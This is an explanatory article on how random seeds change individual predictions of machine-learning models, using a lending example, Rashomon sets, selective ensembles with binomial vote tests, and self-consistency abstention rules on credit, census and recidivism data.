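# Cross-seed disagreement as a trigger for abstention or deferral in AI decisions

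## How a random seed can decide a case, and what a system can do about it

Cross-seed disagreement is the difference between the predictions for the same case from machine-learning models that have the same data, design and training procedure but different random seeds. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as a neural network's initial weights and the order of the data. The disagreement matters most where a prediction leads to a decision about a person, because a different seed can then change the decision. Some researchers have proposed that a system should not decide such cases on its own.

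Take a lender that uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses the loan when that probability exceeds 0.20. The probability that a model assigns to an outcome for a given case is its credence. The figure of 0.20 is the decision threshold, the probability at which the recommended action changes. The lender carries out 20 training runs, each of them one complete execution of the training procedure that yields one model. All 20 use the same records, and only the seed varies. Four applicants then receive these credences:

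| Applicant | Mean credence | Lowest to highest | Decision across the 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.185 to 0.195 | approve every time |
| B | 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.28 | approve in some runs, refuse in others |
| C | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | approve every time |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.17 | approve every time |

The cross-seed spread is the range or distribution of credences that the models give to one case. Only applicant B's spread includes the threshold, so B's decision is seed-arbitrary, meaning that another, equally good seed would have reversed it. Applicant A has the same mean credence as B and is just as close to the threshold, but no run puts A above it. Applicant D's credences spread almost as widely as B's, but this doesn't change the decision because they are all below 0.20.

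Retraining a model is more likely to change a decision when the case's risk is near the decision threshold. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained a two-layer neural network 100 times on the same 5,000 simulated records, with a threshold near 0.53. For cases with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3, the central 95% of predicted risks spanned 0.077, and the decision almost never changed. For cases with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6, the span was only a little larger, at 0.095, but two runs picked at random disagreed about the decision 11% of the time.

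### What a seed changes

Training a neural network involves chance at several points. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the initial weights, the order of the training examples, random changes to those examples (such as flipping an image), random operations inside the network (such as dropout, which switches off a random part of it at each step), and tiny numerical differences in the low-level software. Seeds control all of these except the last. A developer can turn that one off, but doing so reduces training speed by about 15%.

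They then varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 networks for each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, but two runs gave different labels to about 10.7% of the test images on average. Changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variation as redrawing all the weights. Fixing the seed therefore gives a lender only repeatability. Applicant B gets the same answer every time, but another seed might have produced a different one.

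For the kind of data a lender has, the initial weights may matter more than other sources of chance, although Summers and Dinneen concluded that all the sources matter about equally. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 models on five datasets and varied initial weights, data order and dropout separately. On the three tabular datasets, the initial weights caused most of the disagreement, and varying everything at once gave roughly the same result as varying the weights alone. On the two image datasets, the sources differed much less. The tabular and image experiments also used different kinds of network, so either the network or the data could explain the contrast.

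Some models barely depend on the seed. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), disagreement on a single dataset usually arises when training is random and the class of models is not convex, which in practice means that training can settle on many different solutions. Logistic regression has one best solution, and in Miller and Blume's experiments a deterministic solver found it every time, so the credences did not vary. When they fitted the same model by small random steps, the credences varied somewhat, presumably because the steps end near the best solution rather than exactly on it.

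### Equally good models that disagree

The lender can't detect this disagreement from overall accuracy. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a real case similar to the 20 models, in which 100 models of credit-card default were trained with different seeds. The 95% interval for their accuracy was 79.25% to 79.77%, which is too narrow for a lender to choose sensibly among them by accuracy.

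The set of models that perform about equally well on a task is called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L(f) is the error of a model f, L* is the lowest error that any model of the same kind achieves, and ε is a tolerance, the set contains every model with L(f) ≤ L* + ε. Nobody can enumerate this set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues train a pool of models and keep those whose error is within ε of the lowest in the pool. They call these models the empirical Rashomon set.

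Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about equal overall accuracy disagree on individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes this from the broader Rashomon effect, which also covers models that agree on every prediction but rely on different features. The random seed is an especially clear source of predictive multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classifies the seed as an arbitrary choice because a developer cannot tell what effect it will have until the model exists.

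Runs that differ only in their seed may not be equally good, so their accuracy needs checking. On a dataset of spoken letters, Apicella and colleagues found that accuracy varied across initial weights with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If one run is three points less accurate than another, the lender has a reason to prefer the better one, so the choice between their conflicting decisions is not arbitrary.

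One remedy is an ensemble, in which the lender combines the outputs of several separately trained models by vote or average. Averaging makes credences steadier. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, call a procedure stable if two runs on the same data with different seeds differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. They prove that averaging enough models, each trained with a new seed on a random subset of the data, makes any procedure with bounded outputs stable. For a single case, with ε and δ both at 0.1 and the worst possible variance, 320 models are enough, though far fewer usually suffice.

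Twenty runs may still be too few for applicant B. If B's credences follow a bell curve, a range of 0.16 over 20 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.043. The average of 20 runs then has a standard error of about 0.01, which is as large as the gap between 0.19 and the threshold. If B's long-run mean is 0.19, the average of a new batch of 20 seeds would exceed 0.20 about one time in seven, and B would be refused. With batches of 100, this would happen about one time in a hundred. Averaging also hides the models' disagreement about B from the lender, since A and B both average 0.19.

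### Seed variation and data variation

The lender's records are only a sample of the borrowers it might have had, and a different sample would also have produced a different model. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats this as a separate form of multiplicity. Researchers often imitate it with the bootstrap, retraining on random resamples of the training data, with or without changing the seed. Several studies of arbitrary decisions measure this kind of variation, so their figures do not apply to changes of seed alone.

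Miller and Blume measured both kinds on the same simulated task. For cases with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the central 95% of credences had these widths:

| Model | Training records | Only the seed varies | The training data vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 500 | 0.137 | 0.491 |
| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 0.093 | 0.154 |
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 500 | 0.000 | 0.260 |
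| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.081 |

They call the variation from seeds and the variation from new data comparable for neural networks. That is a fair description with 5,000 records, but with 500 the seed produces a spread little more than a quarter as wide as new data would. A narrow cross-seed spread is therefore weak evidence that a credence is reliable. For example, the logistic regression's credences are identical across seeds, yet a new sample of 500 records can shift them by 26 percentage points.

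The two kinds of variation tend to affect the same people. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) found that the cases on which near-equal models disagree often include most of the cases whose prediction changes when a developer updates the model on new data. So disagreement among good models may identify many of the right applicants even where it understates how uncertain their credences are. Developers also have a practical reason not to resample the data. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles trained on the full dataset, with random initial weights and data order, performed better than bootstrapped ones.

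### Hard to predict is not the same as unstable

Suppose all 20 runs give a credence of 0.55 that an applicant will default. If the models are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 45 out of every 100 such applicants will repay. Predicting default will be wrong for those 45, even though the runs agree completely.

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, use the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the randomness of the event itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Cross-seed spread reflects part of the epistemic uncertainty.

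For applicant B it is a very small part of the whole. When the outcome is either default or repayment, and p is the credence from one run, the total variance splits exactly in two:

mean(p) × (1 − mean(p)) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p across runs

The left side is 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.154. The variance across runs is 0.043 squared, or about 0.0018. So the seed accounts for roughly 1% of the doubt about whether B will default. By eliminating the disagreement, the lender would learn almost nothing new about B's prospects, but would settle which side of the line B falls on.

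Abstaining when runs disagree cannot catch mistakes that every run makes. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports twelve fine-tuning runs on a test of 1,000 items. All twelve runs got the same 920 items right and the same 18 wrong. Results on the other 62 varied from run to run, though the seed may not explain all of that variation because the runs also used different amounts of training data. A rule that abstains on disagreement could catch errors only among those 62 items and would miss all 18 shared errors.

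### Abstaining, deferring and reporting an interval

A lender that knows B's case is seed-arbitrary can abstain, defer, or report an interval. Abstaining means giving no decision, and deferring means passing the case to another decision maker, usually a human. Reporting an interval of 0.12 to 0.28 instead of the single figure 0.19 lets the loan officer see that the interval straddles the threshold. Apicella and colleagues similarly recommend that a case on which good models disagree substantially should count as uncertain and should not come with a single unqualified prediction.

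The formal study of abstention is much older than the study of seeds. Ruggieri and Pugnana trace it to Chow, who in 1970 attached a penalty to abstaining and derived the best rule for a known probability distribution. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed the trade-off that now defines the field of selective prediction, between the share of cases a system decides and its error rate on those cases. A selective predictor combines a model f, which makes predictions, with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system gives its prediction and 0 when it abstains. The share of cases decided, called coverage, is the average of g.

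Coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and the error rate on those cases need to be reported together. For example, a model might be wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. If the system abstains on 100 applicants, including 28 the model would have gotten wrong, coverage is 90% and the error rate on the covered cases drops from 10% to 8%. Reporting only the 8% leaves out the 100 applicants who are still waiting for an answer.

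The classical rule abstains when a single model's credence is too close to the threshold. Applied to the average credence, it would abstain on both A and B, whereas a rule based on cross-seed spread would abstain only on B. The case for the second rule depends partly on whether disagreement across seeds predicts mistakes better than closeness to the threshold does, and partly on whether a refusal that depends on an arbitrary choice of seed wrongs B even when it is no more likely than other refusals to be mistaken.

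Abstaining is awkward for a lender because an applicant who gets no decision also gets no money. Deferring to a human reviewer avoids this if the reviewer has something to add, such as documents the model never received. Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on what reviews and mistakes cost. Reporting an interval leaves the decision to the reader, who can easily misread it. The range from 0.12 to 0.28 shows how much the credence varies between seeds, but B's true probability of default may lie outside it. Miller and Blume give the same warning about their own widths.

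### When the threshold counts as inside the spread

All of this requires a definition of "inside the spread". The simplest is anywhere from the lowest credence to the highest, as in the table of applicants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, defines a viable prediction range this way over all near-optimal models, and adds that the range may include values that none of those models can predict.

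A range from minimum to maximum can only grow as the lender trains more models. If runs are independent and no two credences are equal, the chance that the next run falls outside the range of the first n is 2/(n + 1), or about 10% after 20 runs. On the bell-curve assumption, applicant D's credences have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and any single run has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 0.20. The lender will probably not see such a credence in 20 runs, but it has nearly an even chance of seeing at least one in 100 and will almost certainly see one in 500. Under a minimum-to-maximum rule, D therefore moves from safe to disputed because the lender trained more models, even though nothing about D or the training procedure has changed.

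Other measures stabilize as the lender trains more models. The central 95% of D's credences stays at about 0.02 to 0.18, apart from sampling error that shrinks as the pool grows. A vote share also stabilizes. If 8 of the 20 models refuse B, the share is 40%, with a standard error of about 11 points, which 100 models would reduce to about 5. The same votes give a flip rate of 51%, because 96 of the 190 possible pairs of models disagree about B. The complement, 49%, estimates B's self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training procedure give it the same label. Ganesh and colleagues note in their catalogue of measures that adding models can widen the viable prediction range but never narrow it, while self-consistency can rise or fall.

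The way disagreement is counted can change its apparent size several times over. Summers and Dinneen found that an average pair of CIFAR-10 models disagrees on about 11% of images. Apicella and colleagues counted every image on which any two models in the pool disagreed, and their figure for CIFAR-10 reached about 50%. The two studies used different networks, but most of the gap probably comes from the different counting methods.

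The number of runs needed for a stable estimate is partly an empirical matter. Apicella and colleagues checked the share of a pool of models that falls within the accuracy tolerance. The typical standard deviation of that share fell from 0.097 with 10 models to 0.074 with 20 and 0.032 with 100, though they do not claim that 100 is enough in general. For disagreement itself, *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) derives a bound on the number of retrainings and concludes that a moderate number is enough, even for many cases at once.

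Even when the vote share is settled, the lender still has to choose a cut-off for when a vote is too close to act on. D's long-run share of refusals is under 1% and B's is about 40%. Few people would want the two treated alike, so the cut-off should fall somewhere between them. One published rule sets it with a statistical test on the votes.

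## Selective ensembles: abstaining when the vote is too close

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proposed this test. A selective ensemble, as they call it, gives the majority's answer only when the vote is so lopsided that a fair coin would rarely produce it. Otherwise it abstains. For the lender, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the number of models, n, and a tolerance for error, α, which is usually 0.05.
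2. Train n models, each with a newly drawn seed.
3. For each applicant, turn every model's credence into a vote to approve or refuse, and count the votes.
4. Run a two-sided binomial test on the count. Its p-value is the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly in either direction.
5. Give the majority's decision if p ≤ α, and abstain otherwise.

If the leading decision has a votes, and a is more than half of n, the p-value is

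p = 2 × [C(n, a) + C(n, a + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n.

All 20 of the lender's models approved applicants A, C and D. A vote of 20 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.000002, so all three get their loans. The vote on applicant B was 12 to 8. Twenty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about half the time (p = 0.50), so the lender abstains on B.

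The coin is separate from the decision threshold of 0.20, which each model applies to its own credence before the votes are counted. The test therefore ignores how far each credence lies from the threshold. Credences of 0.201 and 0.60 each count as one vote to refuse. If the models' credences for an applicant all fell between 0.198 and 0.202, with half below the threshold and half above it, the lender would abstain even though the models almost agree about the risk.

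Small ensembles need near-unanimity, or can't answer at all:

| Models | Vote needed at α = 0.05 | Vote needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | always abstains | always abstains |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 10 to 0 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 13 to 2 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 17 to 3 |

With five models, even a 5 to 0 vote has a p-value of 0.0625, because five coin tosses all land the same way once in 16 tries. With ten models, 9 to 1 passes the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.021), but 8 to 2 does not (p = 0.11). With twenty, 15 to 5 passes (p = 0.041), but 14 to 6 does not (p = 0.12).

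### Why testing the leader is legitimate

When there are more than two labels, the test compares only the two with the most votes. One of Black and colleagues' datasets has three labels, for low, medium and high doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Suppose 13 of 20 models vote for a low dose, 4 for medium and 3 for high. The test compares the 13 votes with the 4, which gives p = 0.049, and the ensemble answers "low". If all seven other models had voted for medium, the split would be 13 to 7, with p = 0.26, and the ensemble would abstain.

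An ensemble can test its leading label against the runner-up even though the votes determine which two labels are compared. In *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, Hung and Fithian (2016) prove that this comparison is valid for any number of candidates. The leader may be ahead by luck, but the two-sided test already allows for the fact that either candidate could have come out ahead, so no further correction is necessary. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were tied among all voters, Trump's share of their combined 490 votes would behave like the share of heads in 490 coin tosses, and a split this uneven has a p-value of 0.006.

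With only two labels, the test is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose most runs would approve an applicant. The 20 models then give a wrong answer only if at least 15 vote to refuse. The probability of that is at most 2.1%, its value when runs are evenly split between the two labels. The two-sided test also counts the 2.1% chance of 15 or more votes to approve, which would not be a mistake. Hung and Fithian's theorem extends this to k labels, where the chance of declaring the wrong winner is at most α(1 − 1/k), or α/2 for two labels. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) similarly shows that, for two normally distributed measurements, a one-sided test of the winner against the runner-up controls the error without correction.

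Hung and Fithian point out that a user could raise α to compensate. A lender who wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong answer could run the two-sided test at 0.10. Five models could then give an answer if they all agreed, so the rule would amount to requiring unanimity, as some researchers do for medical images. With ten, fifteen or twenty models, the change makes no difference, because every vote that fails at 0.05 also fails at 0.10.

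### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee concerns the usual label, which is the label most runs would give a case if the lender could carry out an unlimited number of them. Black and colleagues call this the mode prediction. They prove that, for every case, the probability over the random draw of seeds that a selective ensemble gives an answer other than the usual label is at most α.

The paper also describes this as a limit on how often the ensemble is wrong when it doesn't abstain, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Take an applicant whom 51% of runs would approve. Ten models split at least 9 to 1 for approval 1.3% of the time, and for refusal 0.9% of the time. Ensembles therefore return a label for this applicant only 2.2% of the time, but about 42% of those labels are refusals, even though most runs would approve. The 0.9% is well within the theorem's 5% limit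 because the ensemble rarely returns a label in such a close case. An applicant who receives a label can't infer that it has a 95% chance of matching the one most runs would give.

A second result limits how often two selective ensembles differ when the lender trains each from its own fresh seeds. Suppose each ensemble abstains on at most a share β of cases. Each gives a label other than the usual one with probability at most α, so the chance that it fails to give the usual label is at most α + β. Two ensembles can differ only if at least one of them fails, so on average they differ on at most a share 2(α + β) of cases. Lowering α makes a label other than the usual one less likely but increases abstention, so keeping both α and β small may take many models.

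### The test on seven datasets

Black and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two image datasets. Two of the tabular datasets concern credit (German Credit and a larger Taiwanese set), one uses census records to predict income (Adult), and the others cover epileptic seizures and warfarin doses. The images show clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colorectal tissue. They trained 500 neural networks for each tabular dataset and 200 for each image dataset, varying the initial weights. From these networks they drew 24 ensembles of each size for tabular data and 10 for images, and compared the ensembles' answers in pairs on every test case. They did the same with single models as a baseline.

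A case counts as disputed if at least one pair disagrees about it. The table gives the share of disputed cases for single models and for ordinary ensembles, which always give the majority's answer. It also gives the share of cases on which a selective ensemble abstains. Each ensemble has 20 models, and α is 0.05.

| Dataset | Disputed between single models | Disputed between ordinary ensembles | Selective ensemble abstains |
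|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The reported share of cases on which selective ensembles disagreed with each other was zero on every dataset. It was also zero in a companion experiment, where the models differed by one removed training record instead of by seed.

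The 57% for German Credit includes every applicant on whom any of the 24 models differed, so an average pair of models disagrees about fewer. German Credit is also by far the smallest dataset, with 1,000 records, so its models had the least training data. An appendix to the paper gives higher figures for single models on the two image datasets, 11.3% and 6.6%, without explaining the difference.

Ordinary ensembles remove most conflicting predictions while still deciding every case. On Taiwanese Credit, majority voting among 20 models reduces the share of applicants with conflicting predictions from 8.2% to 2.1%. The selective ensemble removes the remaining conflicts by abstaining on 2.3% of applicants. On every dataset, a single selective ensemble abstains on at least as many cases as have conflicting predictions across all the ordinary ensembles. The selective ensemble therefore compares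 much less favorably with a majority vote, which some lenders already use, than with a single model.

A smaller α leads to more abstentions. At α = 0.01, ensembles of 20 models abstain on 27% of German Credit cases and on 2.4% to 5.4% of cases in the other datasets. Ensembles of ten, which must be unanimous to make a prediction at this α, abstain on 45% of German Credit cases.

### "No disagreement" leaves out abstentions

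In the reported finding of zero disagreement, two ensembles disagree only if both answer and give different labels. If one ensemble approves an applicant and the other abstains, that does not count as a disagreement. The relation in Black and colleagues' theorem treats abstentions the same way, and the caption of one appendix table refers to zero disagreement "between predicted points".

The paper's abstention rates confirm that it did not count a disagreement when one ensemble answered and another abstained. On German Credit, ensembles of ten abstained on 29.1% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across ensembles. If such cases had counted, a result of zero would have required all the ensembles to abstain on exactly the same cases, so their abstention rates would have been identical.

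Ensembles of five, which the same table includes, never answer, so their result of zero is guaranteed. For larger ensembles, the test makes contradictions rare, because one ensemble would need a lopsided vote to approve a person and another a lopsided vote to refuse the same person. But on a case that splits runs exactly evenly, 24 independent ensembles of 20 would still produce at least one approval and one refusal about 15% of the time. German Credit probably contains some cases close to an even split, given how many cases the ordinary ensembles disagreed on, so a few contradictions would not have been surprising.

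Black and colleagues describe the observed zero as far below their theoretical bounds, but only the bound of 2(α + β) counts it as a disagreement when one ensemble answers and another abstains. On Taiwanese Credit, that bound is 2 × (0.05 + 0.023), or 14.6%, and it would be 10% even if an ensemble never abstained. At least two of the 24 single models disagreed on only 8.2% of cases, so an average pair of them can't have disagreed on more than that. The bound therefore does not show that selective ensembles are more consistent than single models once abstentions count.

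### The abstention depends on the seed

Whether an applicant gets an answer can depend on the random seed. Suppose 90% of training runs would produce a model that approves someone. Ten models vote at least 9 to 1 for approval 74% of the time, and the ensemble abstains the other 26%. If the lender trained two such ensembles, the probability that one would approve and the other abstain is 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 39%. Two single models disagree about this applicant only 18% of the time, and two ordinary ensembles of ten about 0.2% of the time. Here the selective ensemble makes the applicant's outcome less predictable, although it almost eliminates the chance of a refusal.

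The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives these figures:

| Runs giving the usual label | Ten models abstain | Two ensembles of ten differ on abstaining | Twenty models abstain | Two ensembles of twenty differ on abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 9% | 87% | 22% |
| 75% | 76% | 37% | 38% | 47% |
| 90% | 26% | 39% | 1% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

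Adding models solves the problem for the applicant with 90% agreement but creates it for applicants with about 75%, which is close to the share of votes an ensemble of 20 needs to make a prediction. Any cut-off on a finite number of votes has some cases near it, and the number of people affected depends on how many have vote shares in that region. On Taiwanese Credit, each ensemble of 20 abstains on only 2.3% of applicants, so two ensembles can differ on abstaining for at most 4.6% of them. On German Credit the limit is 33%. Black and colleagues report how often the ensembles abstain but not how much their abstentions overlap, so the true figures could be much lower.

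Across many seeds, for example, 60% of models approve Applicant B. About one in eight ensembles of 20 models would approve B outright, roughly one in 600 would refuse, and the rest would abstain. A single model refuses B 40% of the time, so the ensemble makes refusal much less likely. But the seeds still determine whether B gets the money at once or waits for someone to look at the file.

How much this matters depends on what happens after the system abstains. If a loan officer reviews B's file and would approve it, the seeds only delay B's loan. If the officer would refuse, or nobody ever reviews the file, B loses the loan because of the seeds. In the conference version of the paper, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) acknowledge that no outcome may be worse for a person than an inconsistent one, and they expect a human or some other procedure to settle the withheld cases. Their experiments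 do not include that step.

Abstention rates also differ between groups. With 20 models, the ensembles abstained on 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones in German Credit, and on 3.0% of men and 1.3% of women in Adult. Black and colleagues found that gaps in accuracy between groups changed by less than about one percentage point, except in German Credit. They recommend checking abstention rates by group before any sensitive use.

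### The usual label can be wrong

A selective ensemble is designed to predict the label that training runs most often produce, which may not be the true label. Black and colleagues state this explicitly and note that some training procedures reliably produce the wrong label for some cases. When every run makes the same mistake, the ensemble's answer still counts as a success under the theorem.

Their accuracy figures show how little the rule does about such mistakes. They count an abstention as an error when they report the selective ensemble's accuracy, but they also give the accuracy of ordinary ensembles, and the two together show what happens to the withheld cases. For every 1,000 cases, with 20 models in each ensemble, the averages work out as follows:

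| | German Credit | Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 664 | 810 |
| Answered wrongly | 171 | 167 |
| Withheld, and the majority's answer would be right | 83 | 12 |
| Withheld, and the majority's answer would be wrong | 82 | 11 |

On the withheld cases, the majority's answer would have been right about half the time, so the lender loses little accuracy by not using that answer. But on Taiwanese Credit the rule abstains on only 11 of the 178 cases that an ordinary ensemble would get wrong, or about 6%. The error rate on the cases it answers falls only from 17.8% to 17.1%. On German Credit the rule abstains on about a third of the ensemble's mistakes, and the error rate falls from 25.3% to 20.5%, but it answers only 83.5% of cases.

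Models can also agree on a label for different reasons. Black and colleagues prove that two models can give every case the same label while their gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input, differ almost everywhere. Many methods for explaining a neural network's decision rely on gradients. On German Credit, two single models shared on average fewer than two of their five most influential features. Averaging the gradients across an ensemble made the explanations more similar. A lender that has to tell applicants why it refused them would need to check separately whether the explanations agree, because the vote test covers only the decision.

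### More models make a slim majority enough

As the lender trains more models, the vote needed for an answer approaches an even split. At α = 0.05, the required vote is 61 to 39 with 100 models and 532 to 468 with 1,000. With 20 models, the lender usually abstains on applicant B. With 1,000, about 600 would vote to approve, and the lender would almost always grant the loan because it has enough votes to be sure which side has the majority. B's case is still as contested as before, since 40% of runs would refuse the loan.

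That is a good result for a lender who wants every new batch of models to reach the same decision. The abstention rate also depends partly on budget, because a lender who can afford more models will withhold fewer decisions on the same applicants. With enough models, the selective ensemble becomes an ordinary majority vote that abstains only on near-ties. This may not remove the arbitrariness, though. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) object in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that a slim majority can be reliably known and still be arbitrary.

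## Recidivism and mortgage data: abstaining below a set level of agreement

Cooper and colleagues use the majority's decision only if the probability that two randomly picked models agree about the case reaches a set level. This probability is the case's self-consistency, which they derive from the variance of the models' decisions. Training more models does not lower the required level.

To estimate the variance, a developer trains B models and compares each model's decision with every other's, which makes B(B − 1) ordered pairs. If B₀ models decide one way and B₁ the other, B₀B₁ pairs disagree in one order and just as many in the reverse order. Variance puts a cost on each disagreement, C₀₁ in one direction and C₁₀ in the other, so the average cost is (C₀₁ + C₁₀)B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)). Doubling both costs would double this figure without changing any decision. Cooper and colleagues therefore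 set both costs to 1, which leaves the share of pairs that disagree, and subtract that share from 1:

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives about 0.5, whether or not the majority's decision is correct.

In most of their experiments they train 101 models and require a self-consistency of 0.75. A vote of 87 to 14 passes, because 1 − (2 × 14 × 87)/(101 × 100) is 0.759. A vote of 86 to 15 gives 0.745 and fails, so at least 87 models must agree. The requirement barely moves as the number of models grows, unlike that of the binomial vote test:

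| Models | Vote needed for self-consistency of 0.75 | Vote needed in the binomial test at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 18 to 2 | 15 to 5 |
| 101 | 87 to 14 | 61 to 40 |
| 1,000 | 854 to 146 | 532 to 468 |

The required majority approaches 85.4% as the number of models grows, because that is the share p at which p² + (1 − p)² equals 0.75. If 60% of runs approve applicant B, B's self-consistency is 0.52, which is below 0.75, so B gets no answer however many models the lender trains.

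### Resampled data instead of new seeds

Cooper and colleagues vary the training data, not the seed. They set aside a test set, draw 101 bootstrap resamples of the remaining records, and train one model on each. They fix as many other sources of randomness as they can and fit logistic regression with a deterministic solver. They had also planned to study the order of the training examples, but dropped this after their first results led them to focus on how researchers measure fairness.

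Their abstention rates therefore don't measure how many people receive decisions that depend arbitrarily on the seed. On one of their datasets, the rule abstains on 22% to 23% of people when the models are logistic regressions. If only the seed had varied, every run would have produced the same model, and the rule would have abstained on nobody. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, are built using random choices, so their abstention rates may partly reflect seed variation.

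The formula uses only the models' votes, so a lender could apply it to 101 models that differ only in seed. The experiments are evidence about how such a rule behaves once models disagree, including which people get no answer. With neural networks, the lender should expect fewer abstentions when varying the seed than when resampling the data, since Miller and Blume found that changing the seed shifted credences less than new data did.

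### Simple and super ensembling

In simple ensembling, each of the 101 voters is an ordinary model, such as one decision tree or one random forest. The system counts the votes, computes self-consistency, and then either returns the majority's decision or abstains.

In super ensembling, each voter is itself an ensemble. The developer draws a bootstrap resample, resamples that again to train a batch of models, and counts their majority vote as one voter's decision. This inner step is bagging, Leo Breiman's 1996 method for stabilizing models that are sensitive to their training data. The voters never abstain individually, and the system decides whether to abstain only after comparing all 101 of them. With 51 models in each batch, as in the recidivism experiments, one super ensemble requires training 5,151 models.

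Bagging turns modest majorities into large ones. If 60% of single models would approve an applicant and the 51 models in a batch were independent, the batch's majority vote would be to approve about 93% of the time. Two such majority votes would agree with probability 0.86, which is above the 0.75 threshold, compared with 0.52 for two single models. The real effect is smaller because the models in a batch share one resample.

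Super ensembling thus answers many cases on which simple ensembling abstains. On these cases, single models disagree most and the majority is most likely to be wrong, so the error rate on answered cases rises.

### Recidivism and income

COMPAS is a dataset of 6,167 criminal defendants, named after a commercial risk score that some US courts use. The task is to predict whether each person will reoffend within two years. With random forests, about half the people in the test set have self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter are close to 0.5, where the choice between the two labels is nearly a coin toss.

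The paper's main text gives the share below 0.75 as almost half, but its detailed results give it as about 54%. The table shows results for three types of model. Where the figures for white and non-white defendants differ, it shows both as a range.

| | Logistic regression | Random forests | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of single models | 33% | 36–37% | 38–39% |
| Simple ensembling abstains | 22–23% | 54% | 62–64% |
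| Error on cases it answers | 28–29% | 23–24% | 22–24% |
| Super ensembling abstains | 4% | 11% | 12–15% |
| Error on cases it answers | 31–32% | 30–32% | 32–33% |

These figures imply that a single random forest is wrong a little under half the time on the people for whom simple ensembling gives no answer. The court would lose almost no useful predictions by ignoring the models for these people, but it would have to decide more than half its cases some other way.

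Who gets an answer depends heavily on the developer's choice of model. Decision trees leave nearly three times as many of these defendants without an answer as logistic regression does, and they are less accurate to begin with. In *FairlyUncertain*, a benchmark of uncertainty measures, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) found a similar sensitivity within one type of model. They changed the tree depth in XGBoost, a tree-based method, and recomputed each person's self-consistency and p-value from the binomial vote test. Many people's scores hardly changed. But for the most affected person in each of five datasets, both scores varied across almost their full possible range, so a modest design choice could turn a near-unanimous vote into a near-even one.

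Old Adult is a dataset of 30,162 census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Single random forests are wrong about 17% of the time. Simple ensembling reduces this to 8% on the cases it answers, and super ensembling to 14%. On the cases where simple ensembling abstains, the error rate is close to 40%. Low agreement is therefore a good sign of likely mistakes here, although about 60% of the withheld predictions would have been right.

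### The gap between women and men

Cooper and colleagues also report that abstention makes the Old Adult results fairer. They found that the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates falls from 6.3 percentage points for single forests to 4.1 under simple ensembling and 5.8 under super ensembling, with men having the higher rate in each case. A false negative here is a high earner the model classifies as a low earner.

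The paper defines a false-negative rate as a share of the people who really are high earners, but these figures do not match that definition. The published false-positive and false-negative figures for women, 3.7% and 5.3%, add up to women's total error rate of 9.0%, so each must be a share of all women. About 32% of men in the dataset are high earners, compared with about 11% of women, so men can have more false negatives in total even if the model recognizes high-earning men more reliably.

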